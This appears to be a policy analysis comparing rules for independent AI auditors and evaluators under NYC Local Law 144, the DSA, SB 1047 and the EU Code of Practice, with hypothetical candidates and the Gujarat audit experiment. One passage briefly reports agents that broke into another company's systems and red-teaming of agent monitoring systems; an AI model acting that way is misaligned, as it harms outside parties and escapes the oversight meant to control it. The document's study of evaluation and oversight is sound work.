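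The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance is difficult to judge. None came from an organisation with UKAS accreditation. The government's research with the Alan Turing Institute also found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use.

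The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, wrote the AEF-1 standard to set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. These conditions are directly relevant to the EU Code's definition of an independent external evaluator. They help a reader judge whether an evaluator had enough access and freedom to do its work, which an accountant's licence or an ISO certificate cannot show. But an evaluator with full access and no conflicts of interest may still do poor work, such as writing bad biology questions. If evaluators declare their own compliance with the standard, which evaluators also wrote, a regulator still has to check the declaration.

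No combination of these credentials would fully prove that an evaluator is qualified under the EU Code. Even if a firm combined an accredited certifier's security procedures with the conditions in AEF-1, its client would still need to look at the firm's past evaluations to judge its skill at evaluating the particular risk.

### Proposals for checking auditors

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes that firms use, and accrediting the firms. It chose to start with individuals. A consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year and help develop a skills framework, and can later work towards certification or registration. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, leads the professionalisation work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

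The government considered accrediting firms promising but premature. Assurance firms sell such varied services that one set of requirements would be unlikely to suit them all, and few standards exist for an accreditation body to apply. The government also had doubts about certifying processes, since a certificate could suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't, and a firm with a certified process might hesitate to improve it. It also pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and the cost kept many firms from taking part.

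These are good reasons not to accredit every kind of assurance at once, but starting with individuals leaves a gap. Most of the independence problems the four texts address arise in firms, which own shares, sell advice and depend on large clients. A register of people with the right training would not show that their employer earned half its income from the company they were auditing. A code of ethics could require auditors to disclose this, but the first version will be voluntary.

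AVERI is a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits of frontier AI. He and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, which grade individual audits and do not license anyone. An accreditation body could still use the levels, perhaps by recognising a new firm for audits at the lowest level and extending the firm's scope as its access, security and methods improved. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now, so the body should not yet accept applications for them.

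Under California's SB 813, the state judges whether private verifiers are qualified. As Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed it in 2025, the attorney general would have designated the verifiers, and their certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. In the enacted version, an audit is only evidence that a court may consider. This gives developers less reason to seek a lenient verifier, because a certificate that could defeat a $100 million claim would be worth far more to them than an audit that only helped their lawyers argue that they had been careful.

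Designation under SB 813 is voluntary for auditors, but registration under the companion law, AB 1405, will be compulsory. A registry makes it easier to find an auditor and to notice one who keeps reappearing under new company names. It is less useful for judging skill, so clients should not treat registration as a rating of an auditor's ability.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors surveyed audits in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and proposed a national board to oversee auditors of algorithms. They were especially concerned with outsiders whom the audited company had not hired, such as academics, journalists and civil society groups. Accreditation would help these outsiders get data, because a company could less easily refuse a researcher whom a public board had vetted. None of the later schemes described here gives accreditation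 quite that role, and they mostly certify auditors whom companies invite and pay.

### Should governments license AI auditors now?

A single licence for all "AI auditors" would be premature, but governments could start licensing some kinds of audit and checking some qualities of every auditor.

Licensing auditors saves work. If 300 employers each spend ten hours checking the same auditor, they spend 3,000 hours in total and may still miss something that only a regulator could find. An accreditation body would probably do better with one thorough 200-hour assessment.

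A licence also gives auditors more to lose. An evaluator with annual revenue of €4 million might expect an extra €360,000 next year if it writes one client a mild report. If losing its licence would cost it a year's revenue, a 9% chance that the regulator notices and withdraws the licence would cancel the expected gain. Without a licence, the evaluator risks losing only the clients who hear about the report and care.

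Illinois requires audits of frontier developers from January 2028. If nobody checks the auditors' qualifications before then, the first reports will in effect set the standard for a competent audit.

The UK government's main reason to wait is that audit methods are still immature. An examination written today might reward candidates for using a test that next year's models can detect and defeat. That is a serious objection to fixing the methods for dangerous-capability tests in a licence. It applies much less to bias audits, where the main calculation is division and an examiner can easily check whether a candidate knows when a sample is too small. It does not apply to conflicts of interest, security or honest reporting, which an accreditation body can already check.

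Even skill at finding dangerous capabilities may be testable without prescribing a method. Accredited laboratories regularly take tests in which they analyse samples whose contents only the organiser knows. An accreditation body could give candidate auditors a model with a hidden ability and see who finds it. It would need new models for each round, because candidates would soon learn what to look for. Auditors who find planted abilities might still miss ones that nobody planted, but passing the test would be better evidence of skill than a PhD.

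Accreditation risks entrenching incumbents. A €50,000 accreditation would take 2.5% of annual revenue from a firm that earns €2 million, but 0.005% from one that earns €1 billion. The AI Act's early accreditations went to DEKRA and BSI, which had run testing and certification businesses long before the Act. Small laboratories with the best knowledge of a risk may find permanent legal staff and liability insurance harder to afford than the technical work. Narrower scopes of accreditation, lower fees for small firms and permission to share administrative functions would help. It would also help to recognize newcomers provisionally while an established auditor or the regulator rechecks their first few audits.

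A licensing rule may also take effect before there are enough licensed firms. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported Team-NB's warning that a shortage of notified bodies could "massively hinder" the AI Act. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, but the EU's explanation for postponing the high-risk rules partly supports the warning. Team-NB also complains that legislators left almost two years largely unused before national designation could begin. Much of the shortage therefore comes from poor scheduling. A government can open applications at least a year before it makes a licence compulsory, and count the successful applicants before it sets the date.

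The hardest objection to answer is that a qualified auditor can still give false assurance. Arthur Andersen was licensed when it audited Enron. An accredited assessor can also follow a poor procedure correctly. Jacobs and colleagues found that several of the procedures available for AI in regulated products do not require an audit of the provider's quality management system, although that audit is central to the AI Act's own procedure. A manufacturer could pass such an assessment without a reliable way to notice that its model had got worse after an update.

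Companies already advertise independent audits, and most readers can't tell a careful audit from a careless one. Refusing to license auditors would not make those readers sceptical, but licensing can reduce the problem if the licence has a narrow scope, every report states that scope, and the licensing body publishes suspensions. Above all, the body needs to inspect finished audits as well as auditors' qualifications. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the audits of public companies, because examinations and licences had shown only that auditors were able to do good work.

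## Choosing the evaluator and protecting its findings

An evaluator with no disqualifying ties and excellent credentials can still produce a misleading report. The company may have picked it for its weak methods, given it unrepresentative data, or kept its findings from the public. Under all four texts, the audited company chooses the evaluator and holds most of the evidence the evaluator needs.

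Suppose five qualified evaluators have no ties to a developer. Four of them would each detect a particular dangerous ability 60% of the time, and the fifth, which uses older methods, only 20%. If the developer picked one at random, the chance of detection would be 52%. If it deliberately hired the fifth, which would still pass every independence test, the chance would fall to 20%.

### The search and the EU Code's exceptions

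Local Law 144, the DSA and SB 1047 set no procedure for finding candidates. Under the EU Code, the developer must explain to the AI Office before a model's release why its chosen evaluator meets the qualification criteria. It must also publish criteria for assessing applications from evaluators seeking free access after release, so rejected applicants can at least check whether the developer followed them.

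The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* excuses a developer from outside evaluation before release if the new model is similar to one already treated as safe, or if a search for evaluators fails. The similar-model exception works risk by risk, so a model might escape outside tests for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. It has three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
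- the new model scores no higher than the older one on light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
- the developer knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk has grown.

The older model, called the safe reference model, must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. Outside evaluators may never have tested a model from before that date, so the exception can rest on a comparison with a model that only its developer tested. This matters mostly for small, cheap models, because the most capable models of late 2026 would score well above anything from early 2025.

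A developer could misuse the exception by choosing benchmarks that are too easy. If the reference model and the new one both score 98%, the test may be too easy to distinguish them. A developer could also compare each model only with the one just before it. If models B, C and D each score three points more than their predecessor, every gain looks minor, but D is nine points above model A. The Code seems to prevent this, because B can serve as a reference only if it completed the full assessment, and a model that relied on the exception skipped part of it. This isn't explicit in the text, so the AI Office should ask which fully assessed model the comparison starts from. If a reference model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

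To use the failed-search exception, the developer must search early and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of such a search, not as a fixed minimum. It separately gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. If the call runs for four weeks and negotiating the contract takes another two, the developer needs to open the call at least ten weeks before it wants results.

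A developer that would rather not have an evaluator can publish a call with terms that no sensible evaluator would accept, such as a fee below the cost of the work, unlimited liability or a developer veto over publication. The exception depends on the developer failing to appoint an evaluator, and its wording does not expressly require reasonable terms. A call that offered too little time or access would still conflict with the Code's rules on resources.

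A developer that uses either exception has to justify it in the model report it sends to the AI Office. To test a claim that the search failed, the office could ask the developer for the text and date of the call, the fee on offer, and the reason for rejecting each applicant. It could also ask the applicants for their account. If two rivals each appointed a biosecurity evaluator around the same time, the developer should have to explain why it found none. Small and medium-sized developers can ask the office for help, so one that never asked has a weaker excuse for finding no evaluator.

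The AI Office may learn of a misuse only after the model is released. The full report is normally due by the release date, but a developer acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version. That version must describe how any outside evaluation influenced the decision to release, but it doesn't have to justify having none. The failed-search exception doesn't apply after release. Unless the model is similarly safe, the developer must then give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, which gives the AI Office a second chance to see whether qualified evaluators exist.

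### The contract

The DSA has the most detailed contract rules. Under Article 7 of the European Commission's delegated regulation, the platform and the auditor must sign a written agreement that contains

- a complete list of the obligations and commitments to audit;
- each organisation's responsibilities and who may sign the report;
- procedures and contact points for requesting data;
- start and end dates for the audit work and a date for the report;
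- a procedure for resolving disputes.

The complete list makes it harder for a platform to drop an awkward subject mid-audit. If the parties change the agreement during the audit, the report must disclose the change. But Article 7 leaves the parties to write the dispute procedure, and one that let the platform's general counsel decide disputes would defeat its purpose. An outside arbitrator would be safer, as would a rule letting the auditor publish its view while a dispute continues.

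New York City's rule sets no contract terms, and SB 1047 left them to regulations that were never issued. The EU Code's definition of independence mentions "contractual safeguards" but doesn't list them. A developer that can't show a contract with suitable safeguards will therefore have trouble proving that its evaluator is independent.

None of the four texts specifies who at the company should hire the evaluator. A head of product whose bonus depends on the release date is a poor choice. The EU Code's governance provisions suggest a better one, since they direct external assurance, where appropriate, to the board's supervisory side or another independent body. A developer could extend that idea by having the board's risk committee appoint the evaluator, receive its report and approve any decision to end the contract early.

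### Access to data and models

In New York City, the vendor or employer supplies the data, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule gives the auditor no right to demand more. An employer that has already used a tool may rely on an audit of several employers' pooled data if it contributed its own. Suppose employer A's tool advances 175 of 500 women and 250 of 500 men, an impact ratio of 0.70. Employer B's advances 900 of 2,000 women and 1,000 of 2,000 men, a ratio of 0.90. Pooled, the rates are 43% and 50%, and the ratio is 0.86. Employer A could publish 0.86 and still meet these data requirements, and the auditor's calculation would be correct.

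The DSA instead requires the platform to cooperate. Under Article 37(2), which Prighter reproduces, the platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer questions, and refrain from "hampering, unduly influencing or undermining" the audit. The delegated regulation adds that, before the auditor starts any procedure, the platform must hand over a description of its internal controls, any risk analysis it has done and an explanation of its relevant algorithms. It must then give access, without undue delay, to personal data, IT systems, test environments and staff, including those of relevant subcontractors. The auditor selects its own samples. An error in a test environment that the platform supplied counts as a misstatement, just as an error in a document does.

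The platform keeps one important influence over the audit, because the auditor has to base its criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor compliance. If a platform aims to review reports of illegal content within ten days and does so, an auditor who thinks ten days is too slow can criticise the benchmark. But the regulation's recitals call for a conclusion of "positive with comments" where the auditor considers the platform compliant by its own benchmarks and has remarks only about those benchmarks. An auditor should therefore decide early whether a benchmark is merely unambitious or so weak that a platform could meet it without complying with the law.

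SB 1047 would have given the auditor access to "unredacted materials as necessary" for its work. The California Legislature did not specify who would decide what was necessary, and the clause does not mention interviews or access to the model. Developers would have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, but an auditor without access to the model could have checked only the records and could not have repeated the tests.

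For capability tests, the EU Code's access terms are the most useful. Evaluators should get, as appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning and its internal signals, such as the raw scores it assigns to each possible next word. They should also get relevant information about training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the results of earlier tests. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without express permission. This keeps the questions out of the model's training and stops the developer from preparing a rebuttal before the evaluator has finished.

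"Adequate" and "appropriate" leave all of this open to dispute, so the contract should name the exact model version and the number of queries allowed. It should also provide for retesting if the developer trains the model further before release, since the evaluator would otherwise have tested a version that customers never use.

Two arrangements from 2026 show what evaluators can get without a statutory right of access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes three weeks of tests by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, who had deep access to the systems OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. Three weeks is shorter than the EU Code's example of 20 business days, though that example concerns evaluations of models, not monitoring systems. In August, METR had published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,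 reasoning and collaboration...*, after OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems. METR does not accept funding from AI companies, but an outsider studying agents' reasoning needs records that the developer holds. None of the four texts obliges a developer to admit an outside investigator after an incident, so such an investigation depends on the company's goodwill even when the company doesn't fund it.

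### Staff who talk to evaluators

Documents and test results seldom show what a company's engineers worry about, so evaluators also need to talk to staff. The DSA gives auditors access to personnel, and the delegated regulation's recitals mention secure rooms for interviews. But the contact points in the contract can filter what evaluators learn if every question has to go through the legal department.

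The firing of three OpenAI researchers shows how contested these conversations can become. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

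The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

These accounts don't establish who was right. A developer has good reason to control who shares trade secrets or details of a security weakness, even with a trusted evaluator. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees may still fear for their jobs. Those who do will tell an evaluator only what they know is safe to share, and the evaluator can't know what they left out.

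The whistleblower provisions in these texts do not clearly cover such a case, because METR is not a public authority. SB 1047 would have protected employees who took certain concerns to California's attorney general or labor commissioner. The EU Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include not retaliating against people who give information about systemic risks to "competent authorities". SB 1047 defined "employee" to include contractors and unpaid advisers involved in assessing critical risks, so it would also have protected some outside evaluators who took such concerns to the attorney general themselves.

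The contract can also name the staff who may speak to the evaluator without a lawyer present, list the few subjects that need prior approval, and promise that no one will be penalized for answering in good faith within those limits. The company should give its staff the same rules in writing, because employees rarely see the evaluator's contract.

### Drafts and publication

A company usually needs to see a draft, since it may spot a factual error or a detail that would help an attacker. But seeing the draft also lets it press for milder wording. The DSA's delegated regulation requires the auditor to write the report "without interference from the audited provider". SB 1047, the EU Code and New York City's rule contain no procedure for drafts. A sensible contract would give the company perhaps ten business days to send written comments on facts and confidential details, and leave every decision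 to the evaluator. The evaluator should keep the draft and the final report, so a regulator can see whether "serious weakness" became "area for improvement" without new evidence.

The texts differ more on who may see the final report.

| Text | What the public sees | Who decides on cuts | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Summary of the most recent audit | The rule fixes the minimum content | No routine copy of the full audit |
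| DSA | Report within three months of the platform's receiving it | Platform, on limited grounds | Full report, with reasons for each cut |
| SB 1047 | Redacted report | Developer, on limited grounds | Full report if the attorney general asks |
| EU Code | Findings the evaluator publishes, within confidentiality limits | Evaluator, subject to confidentiality duties and possible delay | Available evaluator reports, within the same confidentiality limits |

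New York City requires employers to publish only their most recent audit, which rewards shopping for a better result. If an audit in March gives an impact ratio of 0.72 and another in May, using different data, gives 0.84, an employer that starts using the tool in June has to publish only the second. An employer that drops the tool after a bad audit without ever using it doesn't have to publish anything.

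Under Article 42 of the DSA, in the text that Prighter reproduces, a platform may remove information that is confidential or whose disclosure would significantly weaken the security of its service, undermine public security or harm users. The European Commission interprets these grounds narrowly in its guidance. Information counts as confidential only if few people know it, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection when weighed against the public interest. For example, a platform could not hide the error rate of its Polish-language moderation merely because the figure was embarrassing. Platforms must mark each removal visibly, for instance with a black bar, and the Commission may treat unjustified removals as an infringement.

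SB 1047 would have allowed redactions on similar grounds, to protect public safety, trade secrets and information that the law makes confidential. The bill also contained a drafting error. It would have penalised auditors, without proof of intent, for violating the paragraph on publishing the report, but that paragraph imposed duties only on developers. The drafters probably meant the next paragraph, which barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation.

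The EU Code's strongest protections cover publication after release. A developer may not block or delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the risk. The developer also may not take legal or technical action against evaluators for their tests or publications, such as cutting off an evaluator's account after a critical paper. This protection applies only if evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure and don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats.

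The provisions on evaluation before release contain no such deadline or ban on retaliation. They require the developer to give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators and to let the evaluators control publication, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A broad confidentiality agreement signed before the work starts could therefore remove much of the protection. An evaluator should copy the rules that apply after release into its contract, including the 30-business-day limit.

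### Dismissal

None of the four texts expressly forbids a company from dismissing an evaluator who is about to report bad news. Under the DSA, the platform would still need an audit that year, and a dismissal meant to avoid a "negative" opinion would plainly breach the duty not to undermine the audit. Such a breach would be hard to detect, because the new auditor must annex its own agreements with the platform to its report, but not those of the firm it replaced.

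The delegated regulation provides a partial check. Each auditor must assess whether the platform met its audit duties in the previous year and is cooperating with the current audit. If the same firm did the previous audit, it must explain how it kept its assessment objective. A new auditor should ask directly whether anyone else began the work and why they left.

The rules for American public companies are a better model. A company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit. The former auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with what the company said. An AI law could adopt these rules almost unchanged. Until one does, an evaluator can ask for a contract under which, if the company ends the work early, the company must pay in full and the evaluator may send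 its unfinished findings to the regulator.

### The Gujarat experiment

These safeguards all leave the choice of evaluator with the company. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors. The auditors visit each plant three times a year to measure its air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

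Gujarat already had many of the rules that people now propose for AI auditors. Auditors had to hold relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so at least some auditors were probably reporting some readings they hadn't taken.

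The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system. They assigned each of the other 233 an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Technical staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

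Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new rules cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the experiment had simply attracted more honest firms. Six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution and found that it had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules, mostly at those that had polluted most.

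The researchers tested the new rules as a package, so they couldn't measure how much each part contributed. They found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

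### What carries over to AI

**Central payment** is easy to apply to AI evaluation. A regulator could charge developers a levy and pay evaluators from it, but the fee has to cover the cost of doing the work honestly. If the computing for a cyber evaluation costs €40,000, an evaluator that offers to do the whole evaluation for €25,000 is either getting the computing from someone else or skipping tests.

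Random assignment is harder. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms with similar qualifications in its first year. An AI regulator that needs a biosecurity evaluator might find three, one with a conflict of interest. Choosing randomly between the other two would still stop the developer from picking the more lenient one, but it would do little to reduce an evaluator's incentive to please a developer it will probably evaluate again. Bias audits are closer to the Gujarat case because many statisticians can do them.

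**Repeat checks** suit bias audits best, since a second auditor with the same data should get the same ratios. For capability tests, the developer has to preserve the tested version and give a second team equally deep access, which adds cost and security risk. Random checks are also less effective when there are few audits. If each result has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked, while an evaluator who does three evaluations a year has only a 49% chance. A regulator should therefore recheck a much larger share of capability evaluations, perhaps all those that lead to a release.

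**Paying for accuracy** may not work for capability tests. The engineering colleges could measure the pollution again, but nobody has an independent measurement of everything a model can do. If evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, both teams would have a reason to use the same familiar tests and could miss the same ability. A regulator could pay for accuracy only where it already knows the answer, for instance in exercises that use a model with a planted ability.

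Gujarat's pollution fell because plant owners had reason to fear the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for the worst readings. More honest bias audits in New York City would not automatically have the same effect, because the city sets no pass mark for impact ratios. A more truthful capability report will change a developer's behaviour only if a bad result can delay a release, drive away customers or lead to a penalty.

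### Selection by the state

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission choose evaluators for general-purpose models. Its AI Office may evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation, and may demand access to the model and its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. These powers have applied since August 2026.

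The experts must meet the criteria that Article 68 sets for the panel. They need current expertise in AI, must be able to work objectively and must be independent of *any* provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This independence rule is stricter than the EU Code's, which lets an expert who depends on income from one developer evaluate its rival, but it also leaves fewer experts to choose from. Panel members may not take instructions from anyone in their panel work and must publish a declaration of interests.

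Article 92 supplements evaluations by evaluators the developer chooses. The Code's evaluators are supposed to test new models routinely, while the AI Office uses Article 92 when it has a reason to investigate. The Article 92 power also gives the developer a reason to choose a good evaluator, because choosing a weak one risks a second evaluation by people it didn't pick.

In the United States, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government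 evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluators based inside a company could see decisions as staff make them, and would depend less on documents that the company selects. But people who share an office with engineers for two years may come to see problems as the engineers do and hope to work for the company later. Bank regulators face the same difficulty with their resident examiners. It would help to rotate evaluators on a fixed schedule and require a waiting period before they can join the company.

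A more basic weakness of selection by the state is that governments have their own interests. A government may use a developer's models in its armed forces, want the company to beat foreign rivals or have promised voters new data centres. It can cut an evaluator's budget or replace its director after an unwelcome finding. Under SB 1047, members of the Board of Frontier Models would have had to be free of outside influence and could not have taken instructions. But each would have served "at the pleasure of" whoever appointed them, so a member who displeased the governor or a legislative leader could have lost the seat at any time.

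The Gujarat experiment doesn't answer this objection, because the researchers assigned the auditors themselves. Under the old system, the state regulator gave most audit reports only a formal review because it considered them unreliable, and industry complained in court that the regulator failed to follow up on them. If the regulator had chosen the auditors, it might have taken just as little care.

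Splitting the powers would reduce the danger. A regulator could approve a list of qualified evaluators and use a public lottery to choose among those without conflicts. A levy fixed in law could pay them, so that neither the developer nor a minister controlled the budget for any one report. State evaluators also need a right to publish, because a developer's evaluator who can publish within 30 business days may tell the public more than a state evaluator whose report the ministry does not release.

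## Five candidates tested against the four definitions

The four texts govern different audits, so no single appointment could satisfy all four. This section tests the same five invented candidates against each text only to compare the definitions.

In each case, the text covers the audited company, which is a hiring-tool vendor, a very large platform, or a developer of advanced models. The work is due to start on 1 January 2027, and any fee is fixed.

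- A is a large accounting firm. Its consulting arm, part of the same legal entity, advised the company on internal controls for its AI system until 30 April 2026, eight months earlier. Few of its staff have tested an AI model.
- B is a non-profit that charges no fees. It uses free computing credits from the company for its own research.
- C is a university laboratory. Its head, who would lead the work, owns €20,000 of the company's shares.
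- D is a start-up. Its founders worked on the system as the company's engineers, left two years ago and sold their shares.
- E is a government testing institute. A cooperation agreement gives it early access to the company's systems, and it tells the company what it finds.

Candidate A is realistic because the Big Four accounting firms wrote most of the first DSA audit reports, according to the DSA Observatory. Candidates B, C, D and E are assumed to have the skills they need.

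| Candidate | Local Law 144 | DSA | SB 1047 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accounting firm | Unclear: "involved in" developing | Fail: "non-audit services related to the matters audited" | Unclear: "best practices for auditors" | Unclear: "adequately qualified" |
| B: non-profit | Pass: no "financial interest" | Unclear: "any conflicts of interest" | Unclear: "independent" | Unclear: financial or operational "dependence" |
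| C: university laboratory | Fail: "direct financial interest" | Unclear: "any conflicts of interest" | Unclear: "independent" | Pass: no "dependence" |
| D: start-up | Fail: "is or was involved" | Unclear: "any conflicts of interest" | Unclear: "independent" | Pass: no "dependence" |
| E: government institute | Unclear: "involved in" developing | Unclear: "non-audit services" | Unclear: "third-party auditor" | Unclear: "contractual safeguards" |

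Fourteen of the 20 verdicts are unclear. No candidate passes more than one text, and none fails more than one.

### SB 1047 and its closest substitute

It is unclear whether any of the five candidates would qualify under California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), because the bill left the meaning of independence to regulations that the state never wrote.

AB 1405, California's 2026 law on AI auditors, is the best clue to what those regulations might have contained, because the same state agency will administer it and it covers the same kind of audit. The legislature dropped an earlier 12-month bar on auditors that had worked for the company, but the enacted text, available from CalMatters, keeps a narrower one. An auditor may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the preceding 12 months, was employed by the company in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The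 auditor also may not evaluate its own work, including any control or process that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company.

A's advice would break the own-work rule if it amounted to designing the company's controls. But AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's, so A's result would depend on the American accountants' code of conduct. D's founders would meet the twelve-month requirement with a year to spare. On a literal reading, the own-work rule might not apply to them either, because the law defines an auditor as a "person, partnership, or corporation", and the start-up didn't exist when its founders built the system. The results for B and C would depend on whether the credits or the shares "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence.

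### A: the accounting firm

The DSA gives the clearest answer. In recital 8 of its delegated regulation, the European Commission counts consulting on internal controls, and even a one-off test of a platform's content moderation, as non-audit services. A's advice ended less than 12 months before the audit, so A fails.

In New York City, the answer depends on whether the vendor changed the tool on A's advice, for instance by no longer scoring applicants by postcode. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published answers to common questions on 29 June 2023, but they repeat the word "involved" without defining it. The department could settle the point by saying whether giving advice counts as being involved.

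A should also ask its own recruiters what software they use. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*, a set of slides for auditors, a business that uses a tool cannot do that tool's bias audit. The department therefore seems to read "using" literally, though the effect on large employers is odd.

Under the EU Code, A's advice does not make it dependent now, because that work has finished. Whether A qualifies therefore depends on its team's skills. It has a good case if it hires two biosecurity specialists who have tested several models and gives them most of the work, but not if it sends its usual auditors.

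### B: the non-profit with free credits

B passes in New York City because computing credits are neither shares nor a loan, but it must still be impartial. The department's published answers are slightly stricter than its rule because they describe an auditor as someone who "exercises" impartial judgment, while the rule requires only that the auditor be capable of it. The answers are general guidance and can't amend the rule.

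The EU Code bars both financial and operational dependence, and computing credits can create either. Replacement cost measures the credits' value better than list price, which can exaggerate what they are worth to the recipient. Suppose donors give B €3 million a year and the company adds credits with a list price of €1.5 million. At that price, the company supplies a third of B's resources. If B could buy equivalent computing elsewhere for €500,000, the company's share is about 14%.

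The credits' cash value is a poor measure of B's dependence if B studies how the company's own model reasons. No other supplier can replace that model, so B's research would stop if the company withdrew access, even if the credits were worth only €50,000. B's use of the credits would therefore settle its case. The AI Office could settle the question for everyone by explaining whether research credits count as dependence and how to value them.

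Under the DSA, the research credits could create a conflict of interest, and B would have to disclose them in its declaration of interests. B's policy of not charging fees, which it adopted to protect its independence, could also exclude it. Article 37(1), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to undergo audits "at their own expense". If B worked for free, its donors would be paying for the platform's audit. It is unclear from the article whether that is allowed, so the platform should ask the Commission before appointing B.

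### C: the laboratory head's shares

Candidate C fails in New York City, which bars any direct shareholding, but passes under the EU Code, which bars only dependence. If a critical report cut the share price by 10%, the head would lose €2,000 and the laboratory would lose nothing, which hardly amounts to dependence. This pass assumes that C has a suitable conflict-of-interest policy, and a good policy would not let the head lead the work while holding the shares.

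C's status under the DSA is unclear because Article 37(3) sets conditions for "organisations", and the head owns the shares personally while the university has no stake in the platform. Yet the head would choose the tests and sign the report, so an outsider would see little difference between the head's stake and one held by the university. By the "beyond doubt" standard of the DSA's *Recital 92*, C should decline the audit for as long as the head is in charge. Commission guidance on whether staff shareholdings count, and above what amount, would settle the question.

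### D: the engineers' start-up

In New York City, the department states in its published answers that people who were involved in developing a tool are not independent "regardless of where they work currently", so D would not become independent by founding a new company.

Those words also suggest that the bar applies to the individual rather than the firm, so a large firm could argue that it may do the audit if it keeps any former developer of the tool off the audit team. D can't make that argument, because the people it would have to exclude own and run the company.

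The same people pass under the EU Code because they no longer depend on the developer, financially or otherwise. Their knowledge of the system also makes them attractive evaluators. D's own conflict-of-interest policy should at least stop the founders from testing safeguards they built.

The DSA falls between these two. The founders left more than 12 months ago, so only the general bar on conflicts of interest matters. The result depends on how much of their work, such as a ranking formula, is still in use. Only the platform can establish this, and it should check its design records rather than rely on the founders' memory.

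### E: the government institute

E's status as a public body settles very little. What matters is what the agreement provides and what E has done under it.

In New York City, E raises the same question as A if the vendor changed the tool in response to E's tests.

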